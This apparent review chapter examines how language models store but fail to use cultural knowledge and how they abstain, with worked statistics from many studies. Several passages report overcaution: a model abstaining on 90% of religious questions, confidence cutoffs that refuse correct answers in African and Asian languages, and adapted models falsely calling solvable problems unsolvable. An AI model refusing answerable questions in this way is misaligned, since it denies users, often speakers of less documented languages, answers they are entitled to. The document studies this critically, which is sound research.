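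Models can also be too cautious. In the test of Islamic schools that Elmahjub and colleagues describe, a Gemini model made errors on only 1% of questions but abstained on 90%. Someone with a religious question might prefer no answer to a false ruling, but would rarely get an answer from this model.

Sometimes the best answer is to refer the user to someone who knows. Suppose a hospice nurse asks how to prepare the body of a patient from a small community whose funeral customs the model has never read about. General advice to be respectful would be correct, but the nurse still wouldn't know whether strangers may wash the body. The model could answer: "I don't know this community's customs, and its neighbours' customs may be different. I'd suggest asking the family, before anyone washes or moves the body, who should do it and whether anything must happen first."

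## Knowledge that a model holds but does not use

Most pumpkins in Japan are green. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green". GPT-4o had the fact but didn't use it until the question mentioned Japan. Similarly, Bhagat and colleagues found that models correctly answered many direct questions about things the same models had got wrong in stories set in India.

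A model has unused knowledge when we can show that it holds the information a correct answer needs, but its answer doesn't reflect that information. If the information is missing from its parameters, the model can answer correctly only by luck or inference. A wrong answer can look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. More training text about Japanese pumpkins would have done little for GPT-4o, which already had the relevant knowledge. But if a model never learned the name of a towel, rewording the question can't supply it.

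### Stored but hard to recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts a model lacks from facts it stores but fails to recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of which reversed the direction of the original sentence. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played its first show, and the reverse question might ask which band played its first show at that club.

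GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and no more than 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

These definitions make a gap likely, because a fact counts as "stored" if the model succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but as "known" only if it succeeds on all four questions. The same definitions applied to famous and obscure subjects, so they can't explain why the gap was wider for obscure ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. It directly recalled 63% of the stored facts from the least visited pages and 85% of those from the most visited.

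Some errors on rare facts that earlier researchers attributed to missing knowledge may therefore be failures of recall, at least in the newest models. But developers very likely train on even rarely visited Wikipedia pages, so we can infer little from this result about a village craft that has no page.

### What each test can prove

The simplest test for unused knowledge is to rephrase the question, as Kim and colleagues did, or ask it in another language. A right answer that would be hard to guess almost certainly means that the model had the information. Failure in every language is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because another wording might have worked. Markers also need to be careful when comparing languages. *PolyFact* (2026) found models that answered correctly, but in English, when asked a question in another language. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency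 in LLMs* (2026) notes that if a person has two nationalities, a model may favour one in English and the other in another language without being wrong in either.

Another test offers the answer among several options. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 72B for the word that means managing a country's international relations without input from others. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, but it picked "unilateralism" out of four options in every order they tried. That choice alone is weak evidence that the model knew the word, because a model can pick whichever option best fits the definition. When they replaced the right answers with near misses, the models chose the near miss 28% to 41% of the time.

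They therefore also gave the models the first letter of each word. Of the English words that models had failed to produce in 21 attempts, they produced 11% in another 20 attempts without help. The correct first letter raised this to 62%, while a wrong letter lowered it to 5%. This is better evidence that the models knew the words, although they may have searched all the words they knew with that letter for one that fitted. The method may not work for customs, since it recovered only 2% of answers on a set of 300 facts that weren't about vocabulary. Asking the models whether they knew a word was no substitute, because a model that reported having it on the tip of its tongue was no more likely to recognise it.

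Researchers can also look inside the model with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input. They might train it to predict which culture a name comes from, then test it on new names. If it succeeds, the numbers contain enough information to identify the culture, but the model doesn't necessarily use that information when it answers. The probe was trained on the correct labels, so it can rely on anything that correlates with them, such as spelling.

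Researchers have to change an internal state to learn whether it affects the answer. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy part of its internal state from the first run into the second, and see whether the second answer changes. If it does, the copied state influences the answer, but this doesn't show that the model already had the information when it processed the second prompt, because the information may have come from the first run. Copying a state near the last layer also shows little, because by then the state almost directly determines the answer.

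### Gods from ten mythologies

Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, used most of these tests on mythology, though not the first-letter one. They took 27 roles and motifs, such as the sun god, from a standard index of folk literature. For each one they identified a figure in Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian tradition. They then tested 18 open models with about 1 to 34 billion parameters in three ways:

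- **Probe:** the model read a sentence with a figure's name and role, and a probe predicted the culture from its internal state.
- **Options:** the model saw the figures that fill one role in all ten cultures and chose the one from a named culture.
- **Free answer:** the model read the role and the culture and had to supply the name.

Guessing would give 10% on the first two. The table shows the percentage correct for five of the models and the average of all 18.

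| Model | Probe | Options | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75 | 40 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 74 | 25 |
| Phi-4 14B | 86 | 86 | 31 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 88 | 95 | 35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69 | 95 | 43 |
| Average of 18 models | 79 | 67 | 26 |

Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultures as distinct but lose the distinction when they produce an answer. The probe results only weakly support this, because the probe identifies a culture from a name, while a free answer requires the model to produce a name from a culture. Many people could recognise a name as Finnish without being able to name a single Finnish god. Spelling also helps identify the culture, since a classifier given only the letters of the names was right about 60% of the time.

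The probe's success also depends little on whether a model can supply the name. In the average model, the probe was right and the free answer wrong for 65% of figures, and both were wrong for 18%. The probe was therefore right for 78% of the figures that the model failed to name (65 out of every 83), compared with 79% of all figures. The probe seems to detect something other than what a model needs to produce the name.

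The multiple-choice results are better evidence that models hold this knowledge, because all ten options fill the same role and a model has to connect a name with a culture to choose correctly. But only one option comes from the right culture, so a model might recognise a "Finnish-looking" name without knowing the figure's role. Disputed answers also widen the 41-point gap between choosing and naming. The index lists Thor as the Norse sky god, although the paper says that the chief sky god was Odin. A model that names Odin is marked wrong when it answers freely, but it can still choose Thor from the options because he is the only Norse figure there. The gap is therefore due partly to knowledge that models have but can't recall, partly to knowledge they never had and partly to doubtful marking.

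The models also showed little sign of repeatedly substituting one famous god. When a model got all five versions of an English or native-language question wrong, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, which looks more like guessing. Substitution is clearer in the multiple-choice test, where models chose the Greek counterpart in 49% of their errors on Roman figures, compared with about 11% expected from random errors.

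In the patching test, copying a state from a prompt about one culture into a prompt about another could make the model prefer the first culture's name. The effect was strongest in the last quarter of the layers. We would expect this even if the models had no unused knowledge, because states in the final layers largely determine the next word.

### Culturescope and flattened cultures

A probe can only choose among labels that researchers have given it. Culturescope, introduced in *Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), instead has the model put its internal state into words. The model first answers a question, such as where Greeks like to go on holiday within Greece. The researchers add up its internal states for the nouns and verbs in the answer and insert the sum into a new prompt. The same model then responds to that prompt with a list of related cultural knowledge.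 The researchers do this for every layer, then discard items that have little to do with the question.

They used the lists to measure cultural flattening, where a model represents one culture through the features of another. For an item *k*, such as a dish or a place, they compared how often it came up for culture *y* (*g<sub>k,y</sub>*) with how often it would if items were spread over cultures independently (*E<sub>k,y</sub>*):

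*X<sub>k,y</sub>* = max(0, *g<sub>k,y</sub>* − *E<sub>k,y</sub>*)² / *E<sub>k,y</sub>*

A high *X* means the item is distinctive of that culture. The flattening score from culture *t* to culture *s* is the sum of *X<sub>k,t</sub>* over the items that are also distinctive of *s*. If three Iranian items have values of 4, 3 and 1, and the first two also come up unusually often for Azerbaijan, the score from Iran to Azerbaijan is 4 + 3 = 7.

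The study covered 14 countries and regions and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Scores were high between some neighbours, including from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan. Scores for how far a culture's own distinctive items also appeared elsewhere were low for Assam, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia. Yu and colleagues attribute these low scores to how little the models had stored about these less-documented cultures. The formula makes this likely because it adds up items without dividing by their number, so a culture with only two items gets a low score even if both overlap with a neighbour's.

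The same study contains direct evidence of unused knowledge. The decoded items came from the models themselves, and putting them before the original question raised accuracy from 48% to 55% for Llama 3.1 and by 2 to 4 percentage points for the other two models. Adding an instruction that named the culture changed accuracy by less than two points, which isn't surprising, since the questions already named it.

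Better prompting can therefore recover only a limited amount of knowledge about a culture like Assam's. If a model has stored little about a culture, it needs more information.

### When another language works better

Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, found that models usually answered questions about a country best in English, even when few people there speak it. They wrote multiple-choice questions about the wars, leaders, monuments and national parks of nine countries and asked them in seven languages. On questions about national parks in all nine countries, GPT-4 scored 97% in English, 75% in Japanese and 60% in Chinese.

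Of the facts about monuments that GPT-4 got right in at least one language, it got 63% right in all seven. For Llama 3 8B, the share was 14%. The models therefore contained many facts that some users could not get from them. Part of the problem was poor command of the language. Llama 2 7B got 4% of the monument questions right in Hindi, when guessing would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

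Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate command of a language from access to local knowledge. They gave about 80 models two sets of exam questions, one on local culture and one on subjects that have nothing to do with any particular culture. Each set came in English and in one of 13 local languages. They estimated a model's ability *θ* on each set in each language, allowing for the difficulty *b* of each question:

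*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

The knowledge gap is then

(*θ*<sub>local language</sub> − *θ*<sub>English</sub>) on cultural questions − (*θ*<sub>local language</sub> − *θ*<sub>English</sub>) on neutral questions

For Telugu and Nepali, the average differences were −0.27 on cultural questions and −1.22 on neutral ones, a gap of 0.95. A model that gets half the questions right in English would get about 23% right in Telugu or Nepali if the questions were neutral, and about 43% if they were about local culture. Models still do better in English on cultural questions, but by much less than their weak command of the two languages would suggest. The gap favoured the local language in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

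Translation could account for some of this gap. The researchers translated the cultural questions from the local language into English, while the neutral ones began in English. If translation makes questions even slightly harder, it hurts performance on the English version of the cultural questions and the local-language version of the neutral ones, which increases the gap. Native speakers checked the translations of the cultural questions, but that can't have removed the problem completely. Tanwar and colleagues translated from English, which would have favoured English.

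A more practical result, which doesn't depend on the subtraction, is that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered cultural questions better in the local language than in English for most of the 13 languages. So the advice to ask in English looks outdated for the strongest models and well-supported languages. It may still hold for small models, and none of these studies covers a language with hardly any text, such as Wolof.

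Asking in two languages can help more than choosing one. In the mythology study, models scored 24 percentage points higher on Greek figures in English than in Greek, but 6 points higher on Finnish figures in Finnish than in English. The second difference is barely larger than the 4-point difference between two sets of English questions about Mesopotamia. The share of figures that a model named correctly in at least one of the two languages was 8 points higher than in its better language alone, though a user who gets two different answers still has to find out which is right.

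Sometimes a model fails to use knowledge it holds because of the subject's name rather than the language of the question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, made models' answers more accurate and more consistent across languages by adding the subject's English name to questions in other languages. This helps only if the subject has an established English name, and most village crafts do not have one.

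### Naming the culture

GPT-4o gave the right pumpkin colour as soon as the question mentioned Japan. To measure how common this is, Veselovsky and colleagues used questions with two possible answers, one American and one local. They asked each question in English with an opening such as "I live in Turkey", and again in the local language with no country named. The difference in accuracy between the two versions is the explicit–implicit localisation gap. It was above 10 percentage points for most of the seven models and reached 68 points for Aya 8B in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps, with 22 points for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 35 for the 9-billion-parameter version.

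The table shows the percentage of local answers from the smaller Gemma 2 model, where guessing would give 50%. The middle column shows the effect of steering, which changes the model's internal state but not the prompt.

| Country | No country named | Steering | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62 | 78 | 88 |
| France | 60 | 67 | 90 |
| Russia | 55 | 74 | 86 |
| Turkey | 56 | 70 | 91 |

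Naming the country takes little effort and works well here, but the test is easy. A model needs only a rough association to rank Sergey above George as a likely name in Russia. As described earlier, naming a country brought much smaller gains on survey questions about values.

Naming the country also made the stories more alike when the models wrote 30 versions from the same prompt. The average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for the smaller Gemma 2, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. An LLM judge found the stories more stereotyped when the country was named.

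### Steering

Veselovsky and colleagues made their steering vector by subtracting a model's average internal state on prompts without a country from its average state on the same prompts with one. They then added the vector, multiplied by a chosen strength *α*, while the model wrote its answer:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *h* is the internal state at one layer and *v* is the vector. Steering recovered between about a quarter and three fifths of the improvement that came from naming the country. The steered stories varied more than those with a named country, and the judge found them less stereotyped.

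In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) built their vectors from sparse autoencoder features instead. These are directions in a model's internal state, like those Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown names. Many have a recognisable meaning. One feature responded to olives and olive oil and was active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. Another responded to tea and was active for 18 of the 22 countries in the study.

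The researchers collected about 200 statements on each country's culture, half of them written by GPT-4.1, and recorded how strongly each feature responded. They kept the features whose activity *A* told them most about the country *C*, as measured by mutual information:

*I*(*A*; *C*) = Σ *P*(*a*, *c*) log [*P*(*a*, *c*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*c*))]

This value is zero if a feature behaves the same way for every country. They averaged the remaining features for the target country, subtracted the average for the other countries, and converted the result back into a vector to add to the model's state.

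Two LLM judges compared stories from the steered 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with stories from the same model when the prompt only named the country. They rated the steered story more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and the other story in 24%, with the rest ties. They judged the steered story to include rarer cultural details in 53% of comparisons and the other story in 17%. When the model was steered and the prompt also named the country, its stories beat those from naming the country alone in 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity.

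These details must have come largely from the model's own parameters, because the vector for Thailand pushes the model towards Thai subjects in general and doesn't contain a list of Thai customs. But the judges rated the stories without reference answers, so an invented festival could seem both rare and faithful to them. The researchers also used the judges' scores to choose the steering strength for each country, which gave steering an advantage in the comparison.

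Steering alone did worse than naming the country for Egypt (5 wins, 11 losses) and Israel (5 wins, 10 losses), but combining the two reversed both results. Khanuja and colleagues warn that too much steering could turn a culture into a caricature. All 22 countries are fairly well documented, and the method needs a collection of statements about a culture to find the features. It also needs access to the model's internals, so ordinary users of a commercial model can't apply it.

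### Diagnosing one wrong answer

Someone who gets a wrong answer can narrow down the cause in five steps:

1. Check the marking. The answer may be correct in another language or spelling, or the question may have two correct answers.
2. Ask in other words and languages, name the place, and let the model reason first. Repeat the original question just as often, to see how much is due to extra attempts.
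3. Offer the right answer among many plausible ones. Then ask about a place where that answer would be wrong.
4. Give the first letter, and compare the results with those for a wrong letter and for no letter.
5. If the training corpus is public, search it for the answer in every relevant script.

The knowledge is unused if step 2 reliably produces an answer that would be hard to guess, or if the model favours the right answer in steps 3 and 4 but not in the comparisons. It is probably missing if every attempt fails and a thorough search of the corpus finds nothing. With any other result, we can't tell whether it is unused or missing. A successful probe alone shouldn't change the conclusion.

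GPT-5.4 gave the wrong name for the towel from Jugihati in both English and Bangla. "Jugihat Gamcha" is not another spelling of the correct name, Buti gamcha, so the answer was correctly marked wrong. The model might also fail under ten other wordings and when it reasons before answering.

Next, suppose GPT-5.4 picks "Buti gamcha" from a list of 20 names. A random guess would do so 5% of the time. Shuffling the list and asking again adds little, because a model that picks the name merely because it is plausible will pick it every time. It is more useful to check whether the model picks the name only for Jugihati. If it did, and also produced the name after the letter B but not after other letters, we could call the knowledge unused.

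But suppose GPT-5.4 also chooses "Buti gamcha" for a village that makes no such towel. "Buti" is a common South Asian textile word for a small woven motif, so the model could pick it as a plausible name without having read about Jugihati. The letter B could lead it to the same word for the same reason. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5.4's training corpus, so the last step is impossible and the verdict is "cannot tell".

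## Admitting ignorance, and training models to do it

If GPT-5.4 never learned the name Buti gamcha, it should answer "I don't know." Developers can train models to give this answer more often, but the trained models usually also decline some questions they could have answered.

### How often models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of abstention, combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. These include questions that nobody can answer, questions with a false premise, and questions that lack a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine. Any reply that avoided a definite answer counted as an abstention, even if it answered part of the question. A small LLM judge classified the replies, with 88% accuracy on a human-labelled sample.

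The 20 models, from 2024 and early 2025, abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset and almost none of those in a medical dataset. Size made little difference, and Llama 3.1 did hardly better with 405 billion parameters than with 8 billion. Training models to reason at length reduced abstention by 24% on average. Models trained this way often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped, without causing many more false abstentions. However, Ling and colleagues found that the wording of a prompt can also produce abstentions that don't reflect real uncertainty.

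AbstentionBench doesn't cover cases like the towel, because most of its questions contain some sign that they have no proper answer.

Tests of obscure facts show that newer models don't always abstain more. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 report, Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy on the AA-Omniscience test but ranked only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know. The Decoder reports a hallucination rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5 and explains that the model often answers when uncertain. This rate covers only questions that a model fails to answer correctly, so it doesn't mean that half of all its answers are false. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

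Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 on ECLeKTic, a set of questions in 12 languages about subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of them. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results, the model said it was unsure 55.2% of the time and answered incorrectly 12.1% of the time. The model was cautious overall, but an average over 12 languages can't show whether it was equally cautious in each.

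### Regions and languages

In an often-cited but now old study of regional differences, *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked models about elections held in 2023. The models' training data ended before those elections, so they should always have abstained. Mistral 7B tended to abstain least on elections in Africa and Asia. Some of the difference could come from elections with a predictable winner, such as Egypt's presidential vote in December 2023.

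Many systems answer only when the model's confidence is above a cutoff, and otherwise abstain. This works only if right answers usually have higher confidence than wrong ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) measured how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On exam questions, seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters averaged 0.82 in English and 0.60 across 16 African languages.

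Grimbly then calculated what share of the African-language questions a model could answer, starting with its most confident answers, without exceeding its English error rate. The average was 7.6%. If the models had ranked all their correct answers above their wrong ones, it would have been 50.8%, because they were about half as accurate in the African languages as in English. For example, a model that gets 72 of 100 questions right in English and 36 in Yoruba could answer 50 of the Yoruba questions, 36 correctly and 14 incorrectly, with the same error rate of 28%.

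Adjusting the confidence scores to match actual accuracy doesn't let models safely answer more questions, because it changes the scores but not their order. When Grimbly did this separately for each language, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy in the African languages fell from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of questions the models could safely answer stayed the same.

The questions may be harder for the models in African languages. Even in English, confidence was a poor guide on the hardest tenth of questions, scoring 0.54. When Grimbly compared questions of equal difficulty in English, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages. The study therefore can't separate weaker confidence signals from harder questions, though in either case someone who asks in Yoruba gets few reliable answers.

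Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, provide the best evidence on false abstention in commercial systems. They tested three systems on 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. The systems chose the user's intention from a fixed list, and a request went to a person if the system's confidence was below 0.9. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly understood "hey siri what's the time" in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so the Swahili and Javanese requests went to a person.

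| System | Handled automatically: English / Swahili / Javanese (%) | Right but sent to a person: English / Swahili (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 59 / 36 / 27 | 22 / 32 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75 / 41 / 47 | 16 / 33 |
| Perplexity Decider | 78 / 48 / 55 | 13 / 24 |

The figures in the last column are false abstentions as a share of all requests:

right but sent on = accuracy − share handled × (1 − error rate among those handled)

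For gpt-6-luna in English, this is 0.78 − 0.59 × 0.949 ≈ 0.22.

Lower accuracy explains only part of the difference between languages. When a system understood a request correctly in both English and another language, the English version still passed the cutoff more often, by an average of 9 to 12 percentage points. Even when Yao and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each language, aiming for a 5% error rate, the systems handled 17 to 19 percentage points more of the English requests than of the requests in the average other language.

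Translating every request into English first reduced the gap at the 0.9 cutoff to about one point. This is an easy fix for a request such as asking the time, but it would help less with a question about a custom that has no English name, and it can't supply a fact the model never learned. The requests in this study didn't involve obscure facts, so a model's caution can disadvantage speakers of less documented languages even when the model understands them correctly.

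### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The most direct way to teach a model to abstain is to fine-tune it on its own successes and failures. In the version that Feng and colleagues tested in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, the model first answers a set of questions with known answers. The developers keep each correct answer, replace each wrong one with an abstention, and fine-tune the model on these examples. The abstentions therefore match the questions that the model got wrong, whereas Kang and colleagues placed refusals at random in their earlier experiment.

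The published scores for ChatGPT on English exam questions are detailed enough to work out what it gained and lost. Let *A* and *C* be the shares of questions it answered correctly and incorrectly, and *B* and *D* the shares on which it abstained wrongly and rightly. The paper reports

*A*/(*A* + *C*) = 0.840, *A* − *C* = 0.422 and 2*D*/(2*D* + *B* + *C*) = 0.579

Since the four shares add up to 1, *A* ≈ 0.52, *B* ≈ 0.18, *C* ≈ 0.10 and *D* ≈ 0.20. Without abstaining, ChatGPT would have got about 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong. Abstaining removed two thirds of the wrong answers and about a quarter of the right ones, and nearly half of its abstentions were on questions it would have got right. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

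The same method failed on a much harder set of questions. Because the model got most of them wrong, most of the training examples were abstentions, and it learned to abstain every time. Fine-tuning on obscure customs could easily have the same effect. If nearly every example about Bengali crafts ends in "I don't know", a model might learn to decline whenever someone mentions Bengal. Developers could try to prevent this by including plenty of questions on well-known facts about Bengal, with the correct answers.

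They also need to let the model reason before deciding that it doesn't know something. Calderon and colleagues found that models can recall some stored facts only after reasoning, so labels based on one quick attempt would teach a model to abstain on these facts too.

### Paying for abstention

Developers can also use reinforcement learning that rewards an abstention more than a wrong answer, which worked for Llama 2 in the experiment by Kang and colleagues. If training rewards only correct answers, abstention may decline. Kirichenko and colleagues observed this in Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved during fine-tuning on sample answers and human preferences, then got worse after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

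*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) warns that rewarding abstention too heavily can make a model abstain indiscriminately. It proposes conformal abstention, a method with statistical guarantees about how often the model answers and how often those answers are right. Across six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the answers the model gave were correct.

Guarantees of this kind normally apply to an average over questions like those used to set the cutoff, which may hide a bad result for a small group. Suppose 98% of the answered questions are in English, with 92% of those answers right, and 2% are in Yoruba, with 10% right. Overall accuracy is

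0.98 × 0.92 + 0.02 × 0.10 ≈ 90%

so the system would meet a target of 90% while failing nearly everyone who asked in Yoruba. Testing each language separately would expose this, but it takes labelled examples. One such method that Yao and colleagues tried needed at least 300 per language before it could certify a cutoff in more than half of cases, and then on only two of the three systems.

Reinforcement learning is also hard to use for customs that nobody has written down, because the scoring program has no correct answer to compare the model's answer with. Developers could ask about invented customs instead, since a model should never describe those. But if every unfamiliar name in training is invented, the model may learn that unfamiliar customs don't exist, and deny real ones instead of confabulating about them. Rewarding "I don't know of it" more than "There is no such custom" should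 reduce this risk.

### Asking for a second opinion in another language

Some methods for getting a model to abstain need no training and use its replies in several languages. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, developed one after finding that methods designed for English worked badly in other languages. When they asked Aya 13B for its confidence in languages with little text, it gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question.

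In their method, the model generates an answer, then writes a paragraph of feedback on it in each of three related languages. It uses the feedback to classify the answer as true or false, and abstains if it classifies the answer as false.

With GPT-4 and translated exam questions in seven South Asian languages, including Bengali and Tamil, this led to the right decision 67.8% of the time, meaning that the model answered when its answer was correct and abstained when it wasn't. Feedback in the language of the question gave 61.3%, feedback in English 61.7%, and feedback in randomly chosen languages 63.1%. Having Aya, a smaller but more multilingual model, write the feedback for GPT-4 raised the result to 71.5%. The score doesn't show how often the model abstained when its answer would have been correct. A model that would get only 30% of questions right could score 70% by never answering.

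Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, compares answers instead of asking for feedback. The method translates a question into six other languages, has the model answer each version, and translates the answers back. It then picks the answer most similar to the rest and abstains if the similarity is too low. Duwal scored it by

effective accuracy = share of right decisions × share of questions answered

For Bengali, the best score was 0.420, which was 71.2% higher than the 0.245 accuracy of models that always answered. The best score was also 15.5% higher than that baseline for English, but 24.6% lower for Yoruba and 11.6% lower for Japanese. Duwal suggests that poor translation explains the Yoruba result.

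The gain for Bengali is less impressive than it looks. The questions had four options, so the original 0.245 was no better than guessing. The scoring also rewards abstention by a weak model even when the abstentions are random. A model with an accuracy of 0.245 that declined 26% of questions at random would score

0.74 × (0.74 × 0.245 + 0.26 × 0.755) ≈ 0.279

which is already 14% higher. There were only 200 questions per language, and the paper doesn't report false abstentions separately.

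Feedback can also be wrong and talk a model out of a correct decision. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CausalAbstain*, try to use it only when it matters. The model judges its proposed answer three times without feedback, then three times with feedback in each language. The method compares two quantities:

direct effect = JSD(judgements without feedback, coin toss)

indirect effect = JSD(judgements with feedback, judgements without feedback)

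The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the direct effect is at least as large as the indirect effect in every language, the model relies on the judgements it made without feedback. Otherwise it takes a majority vote over the judgements it made with feedback in all the languages.

For GPT-4o, this method led to the right decision on 73.8% of translated exam questions, compared with 72.5% for the earlier feedback method, and on 75.4% of commonsense questions, compared with 73.0%. These gains are small given the extra computation: with three feedback languages, the method needs about 22 model calls per question, while the earlier one needs five. The comparison also measures how strongly feedback changes the model's judgement, not whether the change is an improvement, so confident but false feedback in Bengali could have a large effect.

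### When every language repeats the same account

Agreement between languages is good evidence only if the model's errors differ from one language to another. Suppose a model answers a four-option question in three languages and is right 40% of the time in each. If its errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, all three answers will be right 6.4% of the time (0.4³) and will agree on a wrong option 2.4% of the time (3 × 0.2³). When all three agree, they are therefore right in

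0.064 / (0.064 + 0.024) ≈ 73% of cases

Now suppose that one wrong option is the account that dominates the training data, and the model chooses it half of the time in every language. It is still right 40% of the time, but now unanimous answers are right in only

0.064 / (0.064 + 0.125) ≈ 34% of cases

A method that accepts unanimous answers would mostly let the substitution through. Real cases could be worse, because all the answers come from the same parameters, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

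Asking other models might not help either. In the Indonesian test described earlier, models from three companies often gave the same wrong answer. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-4 made its best decisions when the pieces of feedback conflicted, but there may be no conflict if the feedback in every language repeats the dominant account.

Choosing related languages has a drawback too, since they may bring in the customs of neighbouring peoples. Feng and colleagues got their best results for low-resource languages by choosing languages from similar cultures. But their questions were translated from English and covered subjects such as United States history and high-school physics, where the dominant account is usually correct. A fairer test would use questions about customs on which the local and dominant accounts differ, and count how often responses in different languages agree on the wrong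 account.

### Unsolvable problems in Greek

An alternative to consulting other languages is to adapt the model to the language in question. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, tested how such adaptation affects abstention in mathematics. They translated 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable ones from English into French and Greek. One unsolvable problem describes a town of 1,000 residents and then refers to "each of the 900 residents".

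They compared Llama 3.1 8B with two adapted versions, Krikri for Greek and French-Alpaca for French. When the prompt mentioned that a problem might be unsolvable, the original Llama recognised unsolvable problems better in English than in Greek or French. Each adapted version recognised them most often in the language it had been adapted to, but also rejected many more solvable problems in that language.

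The adapted models seem to have become more likely to call a problem unsolvable, but no better at recognising which problems were. Krikri solved 14.7% of the solvable problems in Greek, barely more than the original Llama's 14.4%. A probe of its internal states also distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems less well in Greek than in English.

The "false abstentions" in this study differ from those discussed so far because Krikri made a false statement about the problem, calling it unsolvable when it was solvable. A model does much the same when it says that a real custom doesn't exist. Krikri couldn't have solved most of the Greek problems, so "I can't solve this" would often have been honest.

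It is uncertain how much of this applies to culture, because a question about a custom seldom contains a contradiction that a careful reader could find. Greek also has far more text than most underrepresented languages. The need to measure both kinds of abstention probably does carry over. If a team adapts a model to Wolof and it says "I don't know" more often, the team can't call it more honest until they have checked how many of those questions it could have answered.

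### Who bears the cost of a refusal

A model that declines more questions about poorly documented cultures will make fewer false statements about them, but it will also be less useful to their members.

A model has the strongest reason to decline when the user can't check the answer and a mistake would do harm. A nurse who follows a made-up rule about washing the dead may hurt a grieving family. Outsiders also repeat what they read, so an invented name for a towel can end up on a museum label, then on the web and in the next training corpus. Such errors harm members of the culture even if they never use the model.

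The case against training models to admit ignorance is that the refusals go to people who ask about poorly documented cultures. Someone in Paris who asks about local weddings gets an answer, while someone in Jugihati who asks about local towels is told to look elsewhere. The model will often be able to answer the questions it refuses, especially in a language where its confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. People can also often correct a mistake about their own culture. A weaver in Jugihati would spot the mistake in "Jugihat Gamcha" at once and lose a few seconds, though a curator in London might print it.

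That last argument works only for questions about the user's own culture. A Yoruba speaker who asks in Yoruba about a medicine or a tax form can't check the answer any more easily than anyone else. Here a wrong answer does as much harm as it would in English, and a false refusal denies the user an answer that an English speaker would get.

A single confidence cutoff for everyone therefore makes little sense. It is reasonable to require more confidence before answering a question about a burial rite than before giving the name of a towel. Raising the cutoff for a whole language is harder to defend. In Grimbly's study, the models had to decline more than nine in ten questions in African languages to match their error rate in English, and few people would keep using such a system.

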